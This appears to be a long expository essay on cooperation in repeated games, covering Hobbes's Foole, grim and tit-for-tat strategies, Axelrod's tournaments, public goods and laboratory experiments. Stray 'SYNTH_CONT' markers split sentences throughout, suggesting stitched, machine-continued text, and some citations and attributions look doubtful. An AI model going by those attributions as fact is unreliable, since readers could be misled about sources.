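Evidential reasoning and team reasoning are attempts to justify cooperation between people who meet only once. Villagers meet repeatedly, so a man who cheats his neighbour today may lose the neighbour's help tomorrow. Hobbes relies on this risk in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, where he answers a character he calls the Foole.

### The Foole

The Foole thinks there is no such thing as justice. He accepts that people make covenants, which are agreements to do something later, and that they call breaking them "injustice", but he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable. He thinks that because each man has to look after his own preservation and contentment, a man should keep or break his covenants according to which benefits him. Breaking them looks most attractive when the prize would put him beyond everyone else's power, as when an heir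 kills a king to take the throne.

If two people exchange promises, neither has done his part and no government can force them to, each may reasonably fear that the other will cheat. Hobbes says that such promises "are no covenants". He therefore limits the Foole's question to a man whose partner has already performed, or whom some power can compel to perform.

Hobbes then argues, first, that people should judge an act by what they could foresee, so a lucky result doesn't make a reckless act wise. Second, he argues that nobody in a state of war can survive without confederates. A man who breaks a covenant reveals that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. Other people will admit him to their confederation, or keep him in it, only by mistake. He cannot reasonably rely on their mistakes, because he will perish if they cast him out.

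Hobbes's reply to the Foole appeals only to the Foole's own interest, and it works best against a man who cheats openly. A man who cheats in secret may keep his confederates' trust for years. Hobbes has to claim that even the secret cheat takes a bad risk. Whether the risk is bad depends on how likely the others are to find out and how much he loses if they do.

*The Symmetry Enigma in Hobbes* (Haji, 1990) discusses another difficulty, which Kavka pointed out. Hobbes seems to think that in the state of nature the person who must perform first has no reason to do so, while the person who performs second does. But if the second person has good reason to perform, the first should be able to foresee this and perform safely. One possible answer is that they have different information, since the second person already has the benefit, whereas the first must act without knowing whether the other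 is a Foole.

### How much must the future count?

In the modern version of Hobbes's reply, two people play a prisoner's dilemma round after round without knowing which round will be the last. The discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round counts now. It can reflect impatience, the chance that there will be a next round, or both. Axelrod (2000) calls the influence of later rounds the "shadow of the future" and treats it as the basis of cooperation among egoists.

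The simplest threat is to cooperate until the other player defects and then to defect for ever. Game theorists call this strategy grim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash described it in his comments on a draft of Flood's 1952 report and noted that it is an equilibrium if the game has no fixed end.

A payoff of x in this round and every later one is worth x/(1 - d) now. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player facing grim can therefore expect:

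- 3/(1 - d) if she always cooperates.
- 5 + d/(1 - d) if she defects, since she gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round.

Multiplying both by (1 - d) gives 3 and 5 - 4d, so cooperating is at least as good when d is 1/2 or more. By defecting, she gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, and at a discount factor of 1/2 all the later rounds together count as much as the present one. If she cares equally about every round, an even chance of another round after each one is enough.

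Tit for tat is a milder strategy. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the round before. Defecting against it for ever is again unprofitable if d is at least 1/2, but there is a better way to cheat. A player can defect once, cooperate in the next round while tit for tat punishes her, and so restore cooperation. She gets 5 and then 0 in those two rounds instead of 3 and 3. Cooperating is at least as good when 3 + 3d is 5 or more, so d must be at least 2/3. The same limit applies if she keeps alternating between defecting and cooperating:

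| Discount factor | Always cooperate | Always defect | Defect and cooperate in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 13.9 |

(The figures are total payoffs against tit for tat, counted from the first round.)

Tit for tat also has a weakness as a threat. Suppose both players use it and one defects. If the other retaliates, the two take turns exploiting each other, and the retaliator gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If she overlooks the defection, she gets 3 in every round. By the same arithmetic as before, overlooking it is better whenever d is more than 2/3. So if the players are patient enough for the threat to deter, the victim would do better not to carry it out. Grim doesn't have this problem, because a player who expects permanent defection can do no better than defect herself.

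The threat of grim changes the kind of game that two people face. Suppose that d is 0.8 and each chooses between grim and always defecting. Row's average payoffs per round, weighted by the discount factor, are:

| | Column plays grim | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays grim** | 3 | 0.8 |
| **Row always defects** | 1.8 | 1 |

This is an assurance game. Row should play grim if she thinks the chance that Column will play it too is more than 1/7, because she loses little by cooperating in the first round if Column defects. If her payoff from cooperating alone were -16 instead of 0, as when an attack usually kills an unprepared man, the chance would have to be more than about 74 per cent. Repetition is therefore a much better answer to the Foole who cheats at trade than to the threat of a neighbour who may kill.

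### The folk theorem

If players are patient enough, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has equilibria in which they cooperate, but it also has many others. Any pair of average payoffs that the game allows can result from some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than from permanent joint defection. This result is called the folk theorem because game theorists took it for granted before anyone published it. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) starts from this theorem and examines which of these equilibria a population will reach.

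An equilibrium can be very unfair. Suppose that Row cooperates in every round and Column in every other round, and that each will defect forever if the other departs from this pattern. Row averages 1.5 per round and Column averages 4. If the discount factor is about 0.85 or more, neither gains by departing from the pattern. Row would prefer better terms, but defecting to get them would leave her with an average close to 1.

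Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever the discount factor, because neither can gain by cooperating alone. The folk theorem therefore counts against both the claim that people without a government must be at war and the claim that far-sighted people will reach peace. Steady cooperation is not always the best outcome that players can sustain, either. If T were 8, they could also sustain taking turns defecting, which would give each an average of 4.

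### When the players know the last round

All these threats depend on future rounds, so it matters whether the players know when the game will end. Suppose they know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 nobody can reward or punish them later, so both defect. In round 99 they know that both will defect in round 100 whatever happens, so they have no reason to cooperate. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and to every earlier round. They defect throughout and get 100 each, when they could have had 300 each by cooperating. Game theorists call this argument backward induction.

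The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel describes a simpler case. Two players take turns removing one or two dollar bills from a stack on a table. They keep what they take, but the game ends as soon as somebody takes two. With 100 bills, the players could get $50 each by always taking one. By backward induction, the first player should take two on the first turn, leaving $98 on the table.

Real players rarely do this, and some philosophers doubt that rational ones would. The argument assumes that players keep believing in each other's rationality whatever they see. After 49 rounds of joint cooperation, Row must still be sure that Column will defect next, although Column has never done so. Cristina Bicchieri and Brian Skyrms have pursued the related worry that if Row can make Column doubt her rationality by cooperating early, Column may cooperate too, and both will do better than if they had followed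 the argument.

Kavka argued that backward reasoning against cooperation requires only a known upper limit on the number of rounds. A shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and will live less than a thousand years cannot deal with a customer more than a million million times. If both know this, the reasoning can start from that distant point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a game with a constant chance of continuing has no upper limit, so Kavka's shopkeeper is not playing that game. The reply is correct, but it means that the usual model includes a tiny chance of a sale in a thousand years' time. A better defence of the model is that nobody can work out the day on which cheating becomes worthwhile, let alone be sure that the other person has worked out the same day.

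In 1982 the economist David Kreps and three colleagues showed that a little doubt about the other player is enough to restore cooperation. Suppose Row thinks that Column will either defect in all 100 rounds or play tit for tat. Row's own choice has these results:

| | Column always defects | Column plays tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| **Row always defects** | 100 | 104 |
| **Row plays tit for tat** | 99 | 300 |

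Row risks 1 to gain 196 by trying tit for tat, so she should try it if the chance that Column plays tit for tat is more than 1 in 197. In a game of ten rounds, the chance would have to be more than 1 in 17.

Now suppose that Column is selfish and knows what Row is thinking. If Column defects, Row will learn the truth and defect for the rest of the game, so Column does better to play like a tit for tat player until the end is near. Kreps and his colleagues proved that such a game has equilibria in which both players defect only in rounds close to the last, even if Row's suspicion is false. But Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin later showed that suitable doubts can support any level of cooperation, so the folk theorem's problem of too many equilibria returns.

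### Axelrod's tournaments

Since theory allowed so many ways of playing, the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested which did well in practice. In 1979 he invited experts on the prisoner's dilemma to submit computer programs for a tournament. He received fourteen and added one that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other and against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The program with the most total points won, regardless of how many opponents it beat.

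Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, was the simplest and came first. It averaged 504 points a match, where a player scores 600 if both sides always cooperate and 200 if both always defect. The random program averaged 276. Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, except possibly in the last few moves. The eight nice programs took the first eight places.

The experts knew that there would be 200 rounds, and two of the nice programs took advantage of it. Against tit for tat, they cooperated for 198 rounds and defected in the last two, scoring 600 points to its 595. Defecting at the end is only the first step of backward induction. An entry that took the argument to its end and always defected could not have won, because it would have earned little more than 200 points against most of the leading programs.

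Axelrod circulated the results of the first tournament before holding a second, which drew a much larger field of 63 programs. The players no longer knew how long a match would last, because each round had a 0.00346 chance of being the last. This makes the average match 289 rounds and the discount factor about 0.997. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it was nice, it retaliated at once, it forgave, and other programs could easily work out what it was doing.

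No strategy is best against every opponent. Always defecting is best if the others ignore what one does, while always cooperating is best if they all play grim. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) show how much tit for tat's first victory depended on which programs were entered. Two lower-ranked programs, by Downing and Graaskamp, largely determined the order of the leaders. Tit for tat scored 597 against each of them, while the entry that played grim scored only 207 and 307.

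### What the reruns changed

Rapoport and his two colleagues also rescored the first tournament under a different format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent each group's winner to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11 per cent of the tournaments. The two programs that defected in the last two rounds won 30 and 25 per cent, because the finalists were nearly always nice and a small advantage at the end decided the final.

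Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by the number of opponents they outscored. Tit for tat came last with no wins, since it can never outscore the player it copies. This criticism is less serious, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma wants a high payoff, whether or not it exceeds her partner's. A program that always defects never loses a match, even when its payoff is low. Counting wins suits people who want to be ahead of others, as in Piirimäe's account of glory.

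The second tournament has held up better. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times. The results varied because many programs make some moves at random. Tit for tat, which won Axelrod's single run, won about 63 per cent of the new runs. A more elaborate relative by Otto Borufsen, originally third, won 31 per cent. The original runner-up fell to twelfth place, perhaps because Axelrod ran a version that differed from the surviving code.

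The mix of programs also helped tit for tat. They cooperated in 75 per cent of their moves, and many entrants had designed theirs with the first result in mind. When Knight and colleagues added up to four newer programs in every possible combination, tit for tat still won between 61 and 85 per cent of the time. In a tournament of 272 programs, however, it didn't reach the top 16. Designers had trained most of the leading programs against a large collection of opponents. These programs cooperated with one another but exploited weaker players. In a 2004–05 competition marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book on the tournaments, tit for tat finished fourteenth of 50.

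The tournaments therefore support the claim that retaliating and then returning to cooperation works well among players who mostly do the same, but they don't identify a best strategy. Nice programs, or ones that defected only at the very end, did best in both of Axelrod's fields, and the later winners also cooperated with one another.

### Mistakes

A player may defect by accident or misread what the other did. If two tit for tat players each make the wrong move 1 per cent of the time, the first mistake sets off alternating retaliation that continues until the next mistake. In the long run they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes and average 2.25, no better than two players who choose at random. Making mistakes rarer delays this result but doesn't prevent it.

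The obvious remedy is to forgive some defections, but a player who forgives too often can be exploited. Suppose she forgives a defection with probability f, and the future counts as much as the present. Her opponent gains 2 by defecting once, then loses 3 in the next round with probability 1 - f. Defecting brings no net gain as long as 3(1 - f) is at least 2, so f can be at most 1/3. Molander derived a formula for this limit in 1985, and the strategy that follows it is called generous tit for tat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives that strategy's forgiveness rate as 25 per cent for these payoffs, but the entry's own formula gives a third.

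Another strategy, "win-stay, lose-shift", cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different ones. If one player defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again. But against someone who always defects, it cooperates in every second round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it also deters only players who don't discount the future at all, because defecting against it once gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next round.

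Hobbes's sixth law of nature is to pardon past offences when the offender repents and gives some assurance for the future. His seventh is that punishment should be guided by "the greatness of the good to follow", not by the evil already done. Grim breaks the sixth law because no apology can end its punishment.

Mistakes also changed the results when Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament. With a 1 per cent chance of error in each move, the share of cooperative moves fell from 75 to 65 per cent. Borufsen's program, which has rules for escaping from mutual defection and alternating retaliation, came tenth, ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues call this test a little unfair, because many entrants would have written more forgiving programs had they known about the errors.

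### Which equilibrium will a population reach?

Evolutionary models, in which players copy successful strategies instead of working out their best move, can suggest which of the folk theorem's equilibria are likely to appear. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund ran simulations of this kind in 1992 and 1993. In the 1992 simulations, tit for tat ended the defectors' dominance but was then replaced by generous tit for tat. In the 1993 simulations, which included a wider range of strategies, most of the cooperative populations settled on something close to win-stay, lose-shift. Cooperation could also collapse, because players who never retaliate can spread among cooperators, as they can among constrained maximisers, and allow defectors to return.

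Nowak finds that this cycle depends on population size. In each generation of these simulations, a player may copy a more successful player, with a probability that depends on the difference in their payoffs, or occasionally switch to a random strategy. With 100 players, payoffs stayed low in many of the prisoner's dilemmas. With 1,000 players and a 1 per cent chance of a random switch, the population reached the highest possible average payoff in all of them. The random switches kept the large population varied, which slowed the drift towards players who never retaliate. Where taking turns gave higher payoffs than steady cooperation, the players learned to take turns.

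This is the strongest reason yet to expect repeated play to favour cooperation over war. But Nowak's players meet in pairs, in an endless game, and lose only points however many encounters go badly. The result shows how reciprocity might spread through a population, but it doesn't show that a person surrounded by defectors has a reason to cooperate first.

### Groups

In *Introduction to 'The Possibility of Cooperation'* (1987), the political theorist Michael Taylor extends the argument to groups of more than two. He argues against the view that people need a state because they can't otherwise provide public goods such as peace. He thinks that many of these problems are not prisoner's dilemmas, but assumes for the sake of argument that they are. If the same people face the dilemma repeatedly, each can make her cooperation depend on what all the others did in the previous round. Under certain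 conditions, cooperating is then rational for everyone, even if each cares only about her own payoff. Taylor reads Hobbes as treating, in effect, a game that people play once, a reading that fits chapter 13 of *Leviathan* better than the reply to the Foole.

The public goods game in which everyone has 10 and the organiser doubles the pot illustrates how patient players must be for repetition to sustain cooperation. Suppose that four players all give until someone defects, and then all stop for ever. A defector gets 25 instead of 20 once, then 10 instead of 20 in every later round. She gains 5 now and loses 10 each time afterwards, so defecting is not worthwhile if 10d/(1 - d) is at least 5, which means that the discount factor d must be at least 1/3.

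With 100 players, a defector gains 9.80 once and still loses 10 in each later round, so cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 9.8/19.8, or about 0.495. With n players and a pot multiplied by m, the minimum is (n - m)/(m(n - 1)), which never exceeds 1/m. A discount factor of 1/2 is therefore enough for a group of any size when the organiser doubles the pot. If each of the five herders can choose any herd size, a defector would earn 1,296 once instead of 720, then 400 a round if the others went back to 20 animals each. The minimum discount factor in that case is 576/896, or about 0.64.

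The main obstacle in a large group is the threat itself, rather than a lack of patience. The threat works only if everybody stops cooperating when one person defects, which punishes the innocent. When one of 100 players keeps her money, the other 99 each get 19.80 instead of 20. To punish her, they would have to accept 10, giving up 9.80 a round because of somebody who costs each of them 0.20. If each player expects all the others to stop, her best reply is to stop too, so the threat is still an equilibrium. But everyone would gain if they agreed to overlook the defection, which is why Pettit thought that free riders had little to fear from such threats.

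A group could instead decide to tolerate some free riders. Suppose that k of the 100 players go on giving whatever the rest do, but all stop if any one of the k stops. They gain from this arrangement only if k is more than 50, and the discount factor must then be at least 49/(k - 1):

| Givers | Each giver gets | Each free rider gets | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | (none) | 0.495 |
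| 75 | 15 | 25 | 0.66 |
| 51 | 10.2 | 20.2 | 0.98 |

Everyone would rather be a free rider than a giver, so deciding who gives and who free rides is something like a game of chicken.

### Unseen defections

Grim also requires the others to notice a defection. In a pair, the victim can tell from her own payoff. In a group of 100, one missing gift lowers each payoff by 1 per cent, and the others can't tell from that who kept the money. Suppose a player defects in every round until the others notice, which happens with probability c each round, and that they all then stop giving. She gains nothing overall by defecting if d is at least g/(g + cL), where g is her gain from each defection and L is her loss per round after the others find out.

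| Chance of noticing each defection | Discount factor needed with 4 players | With 100 players |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.33 | 0.495 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The same formula applies to the Foole who cheats in secret. He is deterred by c, his chance of discovery, multiplied by L, his loss if discovered, so a loss a hundred times as large makes up for a chance of discovery a hundred times as small. Hobbes can therefore grant that a cheat will probably escape notice, as long as confederates who catch him will leave him to die. Hobbes's reply is weaker in a quarrel over grazing or public goods, where a cheat who is caught loses only a share of the income. It also assumes that the others can expel the cheat without excluding anyone else, which the 99 players, unlike a confederation, cannot do.

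Mistakes make cooperation harder to sustain in a large group. If each of 100 players accidentally fails to give in 1 per cent of rounds, at least one gift will be missing in 63 per cent of rounds, and the grim strategy will end cooperation after an average of 1.6 rounds. With two players, cooperation would last about 50. The group could stop cooperating only when more than three gifts are missing. Accidents alone would then trigger the punishment in about 2 per cent of rounds. But one player who deliberately gave nothing would raise this only to about 8 per cent, so she would run little risk of being punished.

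Taylor's model also assumes that the game stays the same from round to round, which he says a more general treatment should relax. His example of whaling suggests why. After the Second World War, seventeen countries set up a commission to limit the catch, but it could not enforce its decisions, and its members often agreed only to quotas above those that biologists recommended. By 1968 the stocks had fallen so far that only Japan and the Soviet Union were still hunting. Each year's overhunting left fewer whales to protect, so there was less to gain from restraint later. If all the payoffs shrink by a tenth every round, players need a discount factor of 0.55 to sustain the cooperation that 0.495 would sustain in a game that stayed the same.

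## How do people behave when they are put in these situations?

In theory, repeated play can lead to steady cooperation, steady defection or many outcomes in between. Experiments can show which of these people actually reach, and the earliest experiment is as old as the prisoner's dilemma.

### A hundred rounds in 1950

In January 1950 Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds for these sums, in cents, with Row's payoff first:

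| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 0.5, 1 | -1, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 1, -1 | 0, 0.5 |

Backward induction predicts that both players would defect in every round, which would have earned Row nothing and Column 50 cents. Steady cooperation would have earned Row 50 cents and Column a dollar. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that Row earned 40 cents and Column 65. Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reports that Row cooperated 68 times and Column 78 times. These counts and the earnings imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds, both defected in 14, Row alone defected in 18, and Column alone defected in 8.

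Both players wrote comments during the game. Row started out expecting joint defection. Later he occasionally defected because he was unhappy that cooperation earned him less than it earned Column. Column usually retaliated in the next round, and wrote that Row "can't stand success". Both cooperated from round 83 to 98, then Row defected in round 99 and both defected in round 100.

Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence that people don't tend to play Nash equilibria. Nash replied that the players had played one long game, in which each could react to what the other had done, rather than a hundred separate ones. He thought a hundred rounds were too many for anyone to reason backwards through, so he expected the players to behave roughly as if the game had no fixed end, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end". That is close to what happened, although Nash was struck by how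 much money the two had failed to collect. He suggested rotating the partners and not telling players the others' choices until the end. Flood and Dresher published his comment but kept their own interpretation. Results from one pair of players could not settle the disagreement, and many later experimenters have used designs like the one Nash suggested.

### Single encounters

When strangers play a prisoner's dilemma once for money, dominance predicts that everyone will defect, but a large share of people cooperate. David Sally's 1995 analysis of 37 studies of such dilemmas found cooperation rates from 5 to 97 per cent, averaging 47.

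*Homo cooperans* (2026), published in *Science*, is by far the largest study. It used nationally representative samples totalling 101,123 people in 125 countries. Each participant played a two-player game for real money with an anonymous person from the same country, and about two thirds cooperated. According to Frankfurt School's summary of the study, also titled *Homo cooperans*, 69 per cent cooperated, but participants expected only 47 per cent of their fellow citizens to do so. People underestimated how many others would cooperate in almost every country.

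This pessimism would matter a great deal to the moderate in the worked example on Hobbes, who should keep the peace only if the chance of meeting an attacker is below one third. The true rate of defection, 31 per cent, is just under that limit, but people expected 53 per cent. Accurate information alone could therefore bring such a person to cooperate, but not if an attack usually meant death, because the limit would then be about 5 per cent.

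Cooperation also depends on the size of the payoffs, even where defecting is dominant. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran three experiments with 1,993 people. In the two main ones, they varied each of these incentives while holding the other two fixed:

- The temptation to defect, (T - R)/T, reduced cooperation only when the same people played several games with different payoffs.
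- The risk of cooperating, (P - S)/P, had no reliable effect.
- The gain from joint cooperation, (R - P)/R, raised cooperation in every experiment.

The economist Friederike Mengel had reached a different result when she compared 96 games played by more than 3,500 people. On an LSE blog she reports that cooperation was high wherever the risk was low, and that temptation mattered little in single encounters. Gächter and colleagues re-examined her data, leaving out games that broke the condition T > R > P > S or in which taking turns defecting would have paid at least as much as joint cooperation, and the effect of risk disappeared. Gächter and colleagues' own experiments are better evidence, since Mengel's games came from many laboratories with different procedures. Whichever result is right, a player who wanted only money would ignore all three quantities, because defecting pays more whatever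 their size.

People cooperate far more when they have no temptation to defect. *Institutional Preferences in the Laboratory* (2025) compares four games in which a player could do better than cooperate with four matching games in which nobody could. Cooperation rates were 48 to 56 per cent in the games with that temptation and 89 to 95 per cent in those without it. The difference between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game therefore matters in practice, though about half the players cooperate even when they are tempted to defect.

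### Real prisoners

*Prisoners and their dilemma* (Khadjavi and Lange, 2013) compared inmates of a German women's prison with female students. When both players chose at the same time, 56 per cent of the inmates and 37 per cent of the students cooperated. Freethought Blogs' *Real prisoners and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that both players cooperated in 30 per cent of the inmate pairs and 13 per cent of the student pairs. These figures are almost the same as independent choices would produce, since 0.56 × 0.56 is 0.31 and 0.37 × 0.37 is 0.14.

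In another version, the second player saw the first player's move before choosing. This time 63 per cent of the students who moved first cooperated, while the inmates' rate stayed about the same as before. Students and inmates behaved identically as second movers. Both players cooperated in 39 per cent of the student pairs, so about 62 per cent of the students who saw a partner cooperate did the same, although defecting would have paid them more.

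The students apparently had little trust in a partner who chose without knowing their move, but more in one who could see that they had cooperated. The inmates may have started with more trust, or they may have known better how the others tended to behave. According to *Study*, a report in the magazine Reason, the inmates played for coffee and cigarettes and the students for equivalent sums of cash, so the stakes may not have felt the same to both groups. The inmates were all women from one prison, so we can learn little from the results about criminals in general.

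### When there may be another round

To test the theory of repeated games, experimenters let a random draw decide after each round whether a pair plays another. The chance that they do serves as the discount factor. Roth and Keith Murnighan first tried this in 1978. As the chance rose from about 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, first-round cooperation rose only from 19 to 30 to 36 per cent. But their participants played against a computer program and had no chance to learn over many games.

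Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled later experiments in which people played at least seven repeated games, usually with a new partner each time. Their data cover 15 papers, 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their estimates imply these rates of cooperation in the first round of a game:

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
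|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 43% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 58% | 63% | 75% |

Beginners barely respond to the chance of meeting the same player again, but experienced players respond strongly. With experience, players cooperate less if they will never meet again and more if they probably will. The survey draws 73 per cent of its participants from experiments that one or both of its authors worked on, but its main results hold without those experiments.

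With these payoffs, joint cooperation can be an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Across the whole survey, 49 per cent of players cooperated in the first round of their seventh game when joint cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14 per cent when it couldn't. People may therefore not reach an equilibrium even when it would be better for everyone.

A better guide is how sure a player must be that her partner will cooperate before cooperating is her better choice. In the assurance game between grim and always defecting, with a discount factor of 0.8, this threshold was a probability of only 1/7. Dal Bó and Fréchette calculate the threshold for every experiment. Where it was at most one half, 63 per cent of players cooperated by the fifteenth game, compared with 20 per cent elsewhere. Cooperation became really common only where the threshold was very low.

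Two experiments with a discount factor of 0.875 show how much the payoff for cooperating alone (S) matters. If we rescale their payoffs so that R is 3 and P is 1, T was similar in both, at about 3.7 and 4, but S was 0.3 in the first and -6 in the second. The cooperation rate in the seventh game was 86 per cent in the first experiment and about a third in the second.

The closest of these experiments to Hobbes's state of nature had payoffs equivalent to 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and -15 for cooperating with a defector, with a discount factor of 0.75. Cooperation was a possible equilibrium, but a player needed to be 80 per cent sure that her partner would cooperate, and cooperation was very rare. This supports Moehler's view that a lack of assurance can cause a war that nobody wants. The evidence is thin, however, because only 20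 people took part, and they risked money rather than their lives.

Dal Bó and Fréchette also report that most players in 15 of 17 experimental conditions used one of three strategies: always defecting, grim or tit for tat. Win-stay, lose-shift, which did well in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, was never common. Few people always cooperated, although the estimated share was 24 per cent in one experiment. People therefore do make the conditional threats that the theory requires.

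Past partners also influence how people play. A player whose last partner began by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to begin the next game by cooperating, even though the next partner was usually someone else. A player whose last game had lasted 15 rounds instead of 5 was 6 points more likely to do so. Two groups that start with slightly different beliefs can therefore end up with very different levels of cooperation.

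Seeing a partner's face may help a pair recover from a defection. *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas* (2026) describes a game of at least 30 rounds, after which each round had a 10 per cent chance of being the last. A player could push a tray to send 60 points to her partner or pull it to keep 20, so the possible payoffs were 80, 60, 20 and 0. After a defection, pairs who could see each other's faces returned to cooperation. Recovery matters because, in theory, mistakes can greatly reduce payoffs, particularly between two tit for tat players.

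### When the players know the last round

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) studied whether people learn to reason backwards from a known last round. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, they reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 people and then ran their own at New York University. Students played 20 or 30 games, each with a new partner. Each game had four or eight rounds and used one of two sets of payoffs. With R rescaled to 3 and P to 1, T was 5 and S was -1.8 in the mild set, while T was 8 and S was -4.7 in the harsh set.

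| Game | Chance of a grim partner needed for grim to beat always defecting | First-round cooperation as players gained experience |
|---|---|---|
| Four rounds, harsh payoffs | 85% | Fell |
| Four rounds, mild payoffs | 41% | Mostly 40 to 60%, no trend |
| Eight rounds, harsh payoffs | 39% | Mostly 40 to 60%, no trend |
| Eight rounds, mild payoffs | 19% | Rose to nearly 90% |

People seem to cooperate more in longer games because there is more to gain from cooperation, while a player who tries it and meets a defector still loses only once. Many researchers had thought the reason was that people can't reason backwards through so many rounds. If so, games with eight rounds and harsh payoffs should have produced more first-round cooperation than games with four rounds and mild payoffs, but they produced the same amount.

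Backward induction did appear, but slowly. Most players learned to cooperate up to some round and to defect from then on. The best reply to a partner who will first defect in round 7 is to start defecting in round 6, so cooperation broke down earlier as players gained experience. With eight rounds and mild payoffs, cooperation at first held for six rounds, and by the last games it held for four or five. Even after 30 games, cooperation in the first round had not fallen. Simulations based on the players' learning suggest that the decline would continue, but so slowly that much cooperation might survive for a long time.

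Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. As they learn to cooperate steadily until a chosen round, their first defection comes later. It starts to come earlier only after that. An experiment with few games captures only the first change, which explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether experience makes people defect sooner.

### Giving to a common pot

According to John Ledyard's 1995 survey, people in public goods games typically start by giving between 40 and 60 per cent of their money, and give less as the rounds go by. Both parts of this pattern contradict the simple prediction that selfish players would give nothing in any round.

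In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked 44 students how much they would contribute to a shared pot, depending on what others gave. The students were in groups of four, and each had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member. The students stated their contribution for every average the others might give, from 0 to 20 tokens. One randomly chosen member of each group then had to follow these answers with real money, so everyone had reason to answer honestly. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more the more the others gave. Some 30 per cent gave nothing whatever the others did, and 14 per cent raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them.

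The sample was small, but the main finding has held up. Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk pooled 17 experiments of this type in *Conditional Cooperation* (2018) and classed about three fifths of the participants as conditional cooperators and about a fifth as free riders. The shares depend on the game, though. In *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025), groups of five moved one after another, and most participants were classed as free riders.

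A single free rider is enough to make a group of conditional cooperators give less. Suppose that in a group of four, three players each give the average of what the other members gave in the previous round, and the fourth always gives nothing. If the three start by giving 10 each, they give 6.7 in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 1.3 in the sixth, though none of them has become more selfish. If the fourth had also been a conditional cooperator and started at 10, all four would have kept giving 10.

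If a fifth of the population are free riders, only about 41 per cent of groups of four will contain none (0.8 to the fourth power), so we should expect some groups to do well and others to fail. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports this pattern in one of the largest experiments conducted outside a laboratory, in which 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages played public goods games. Groups settled on either high or low levels of giving and stayed there.

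An uncertain ending helps groups less than it helps pairs. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite an experiment by Volodymyr Lugovskyy and colleagues in which people gave no more when the number of rounds was random than when they knew it. Giving did fall further between the first and last rounds when people knew the number. This fits Pettit's point that free riders have little to fear from a threat to stop cooperating.

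### Paying to punish

Punishing one person is a more precise threat, but it raises a second-order problem, because the punisher loses by punishing while the whole group benefits. A selfish player would never punish a stranger, so the threat should deter nobody.

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested how punishment affects contributions to a public good in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). Contributions collapsed when group members had no way to punish one another. When members could pay to reduce one another's earnings, contributions stayed high or rose, and they came close to the maximum in groups that stayed together.

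In Fehr and Gächter's *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), the 240 participants changed groups every round and never met the same person twice, so they could not hope to gain later from punishing anyone. Each unit they spent on punishment took three from the target. Even so, 84 per cent punished somebody at least once, and about three quarters of the punishments were by people who had contributed more than the average against people who had contributed less.

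At that price, enforcement is cheap. In the four-player game with 10 each and a doubled pot, a defector gains 5 by keeping the money, and the other three can cancel that gain by spending a total of 1.67. They can share this cost if each is willing to pay.

People sometimes punish cooperators too, however. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 participants in 16 cities. In some cities, many people also punished those who had given at least as much as the punisher. This antisocial punishment was more common in places with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. With punishment available, average gifts ranged from about 6 of 20 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. Most participants were students, so the figures describe these groups better than whole nations.

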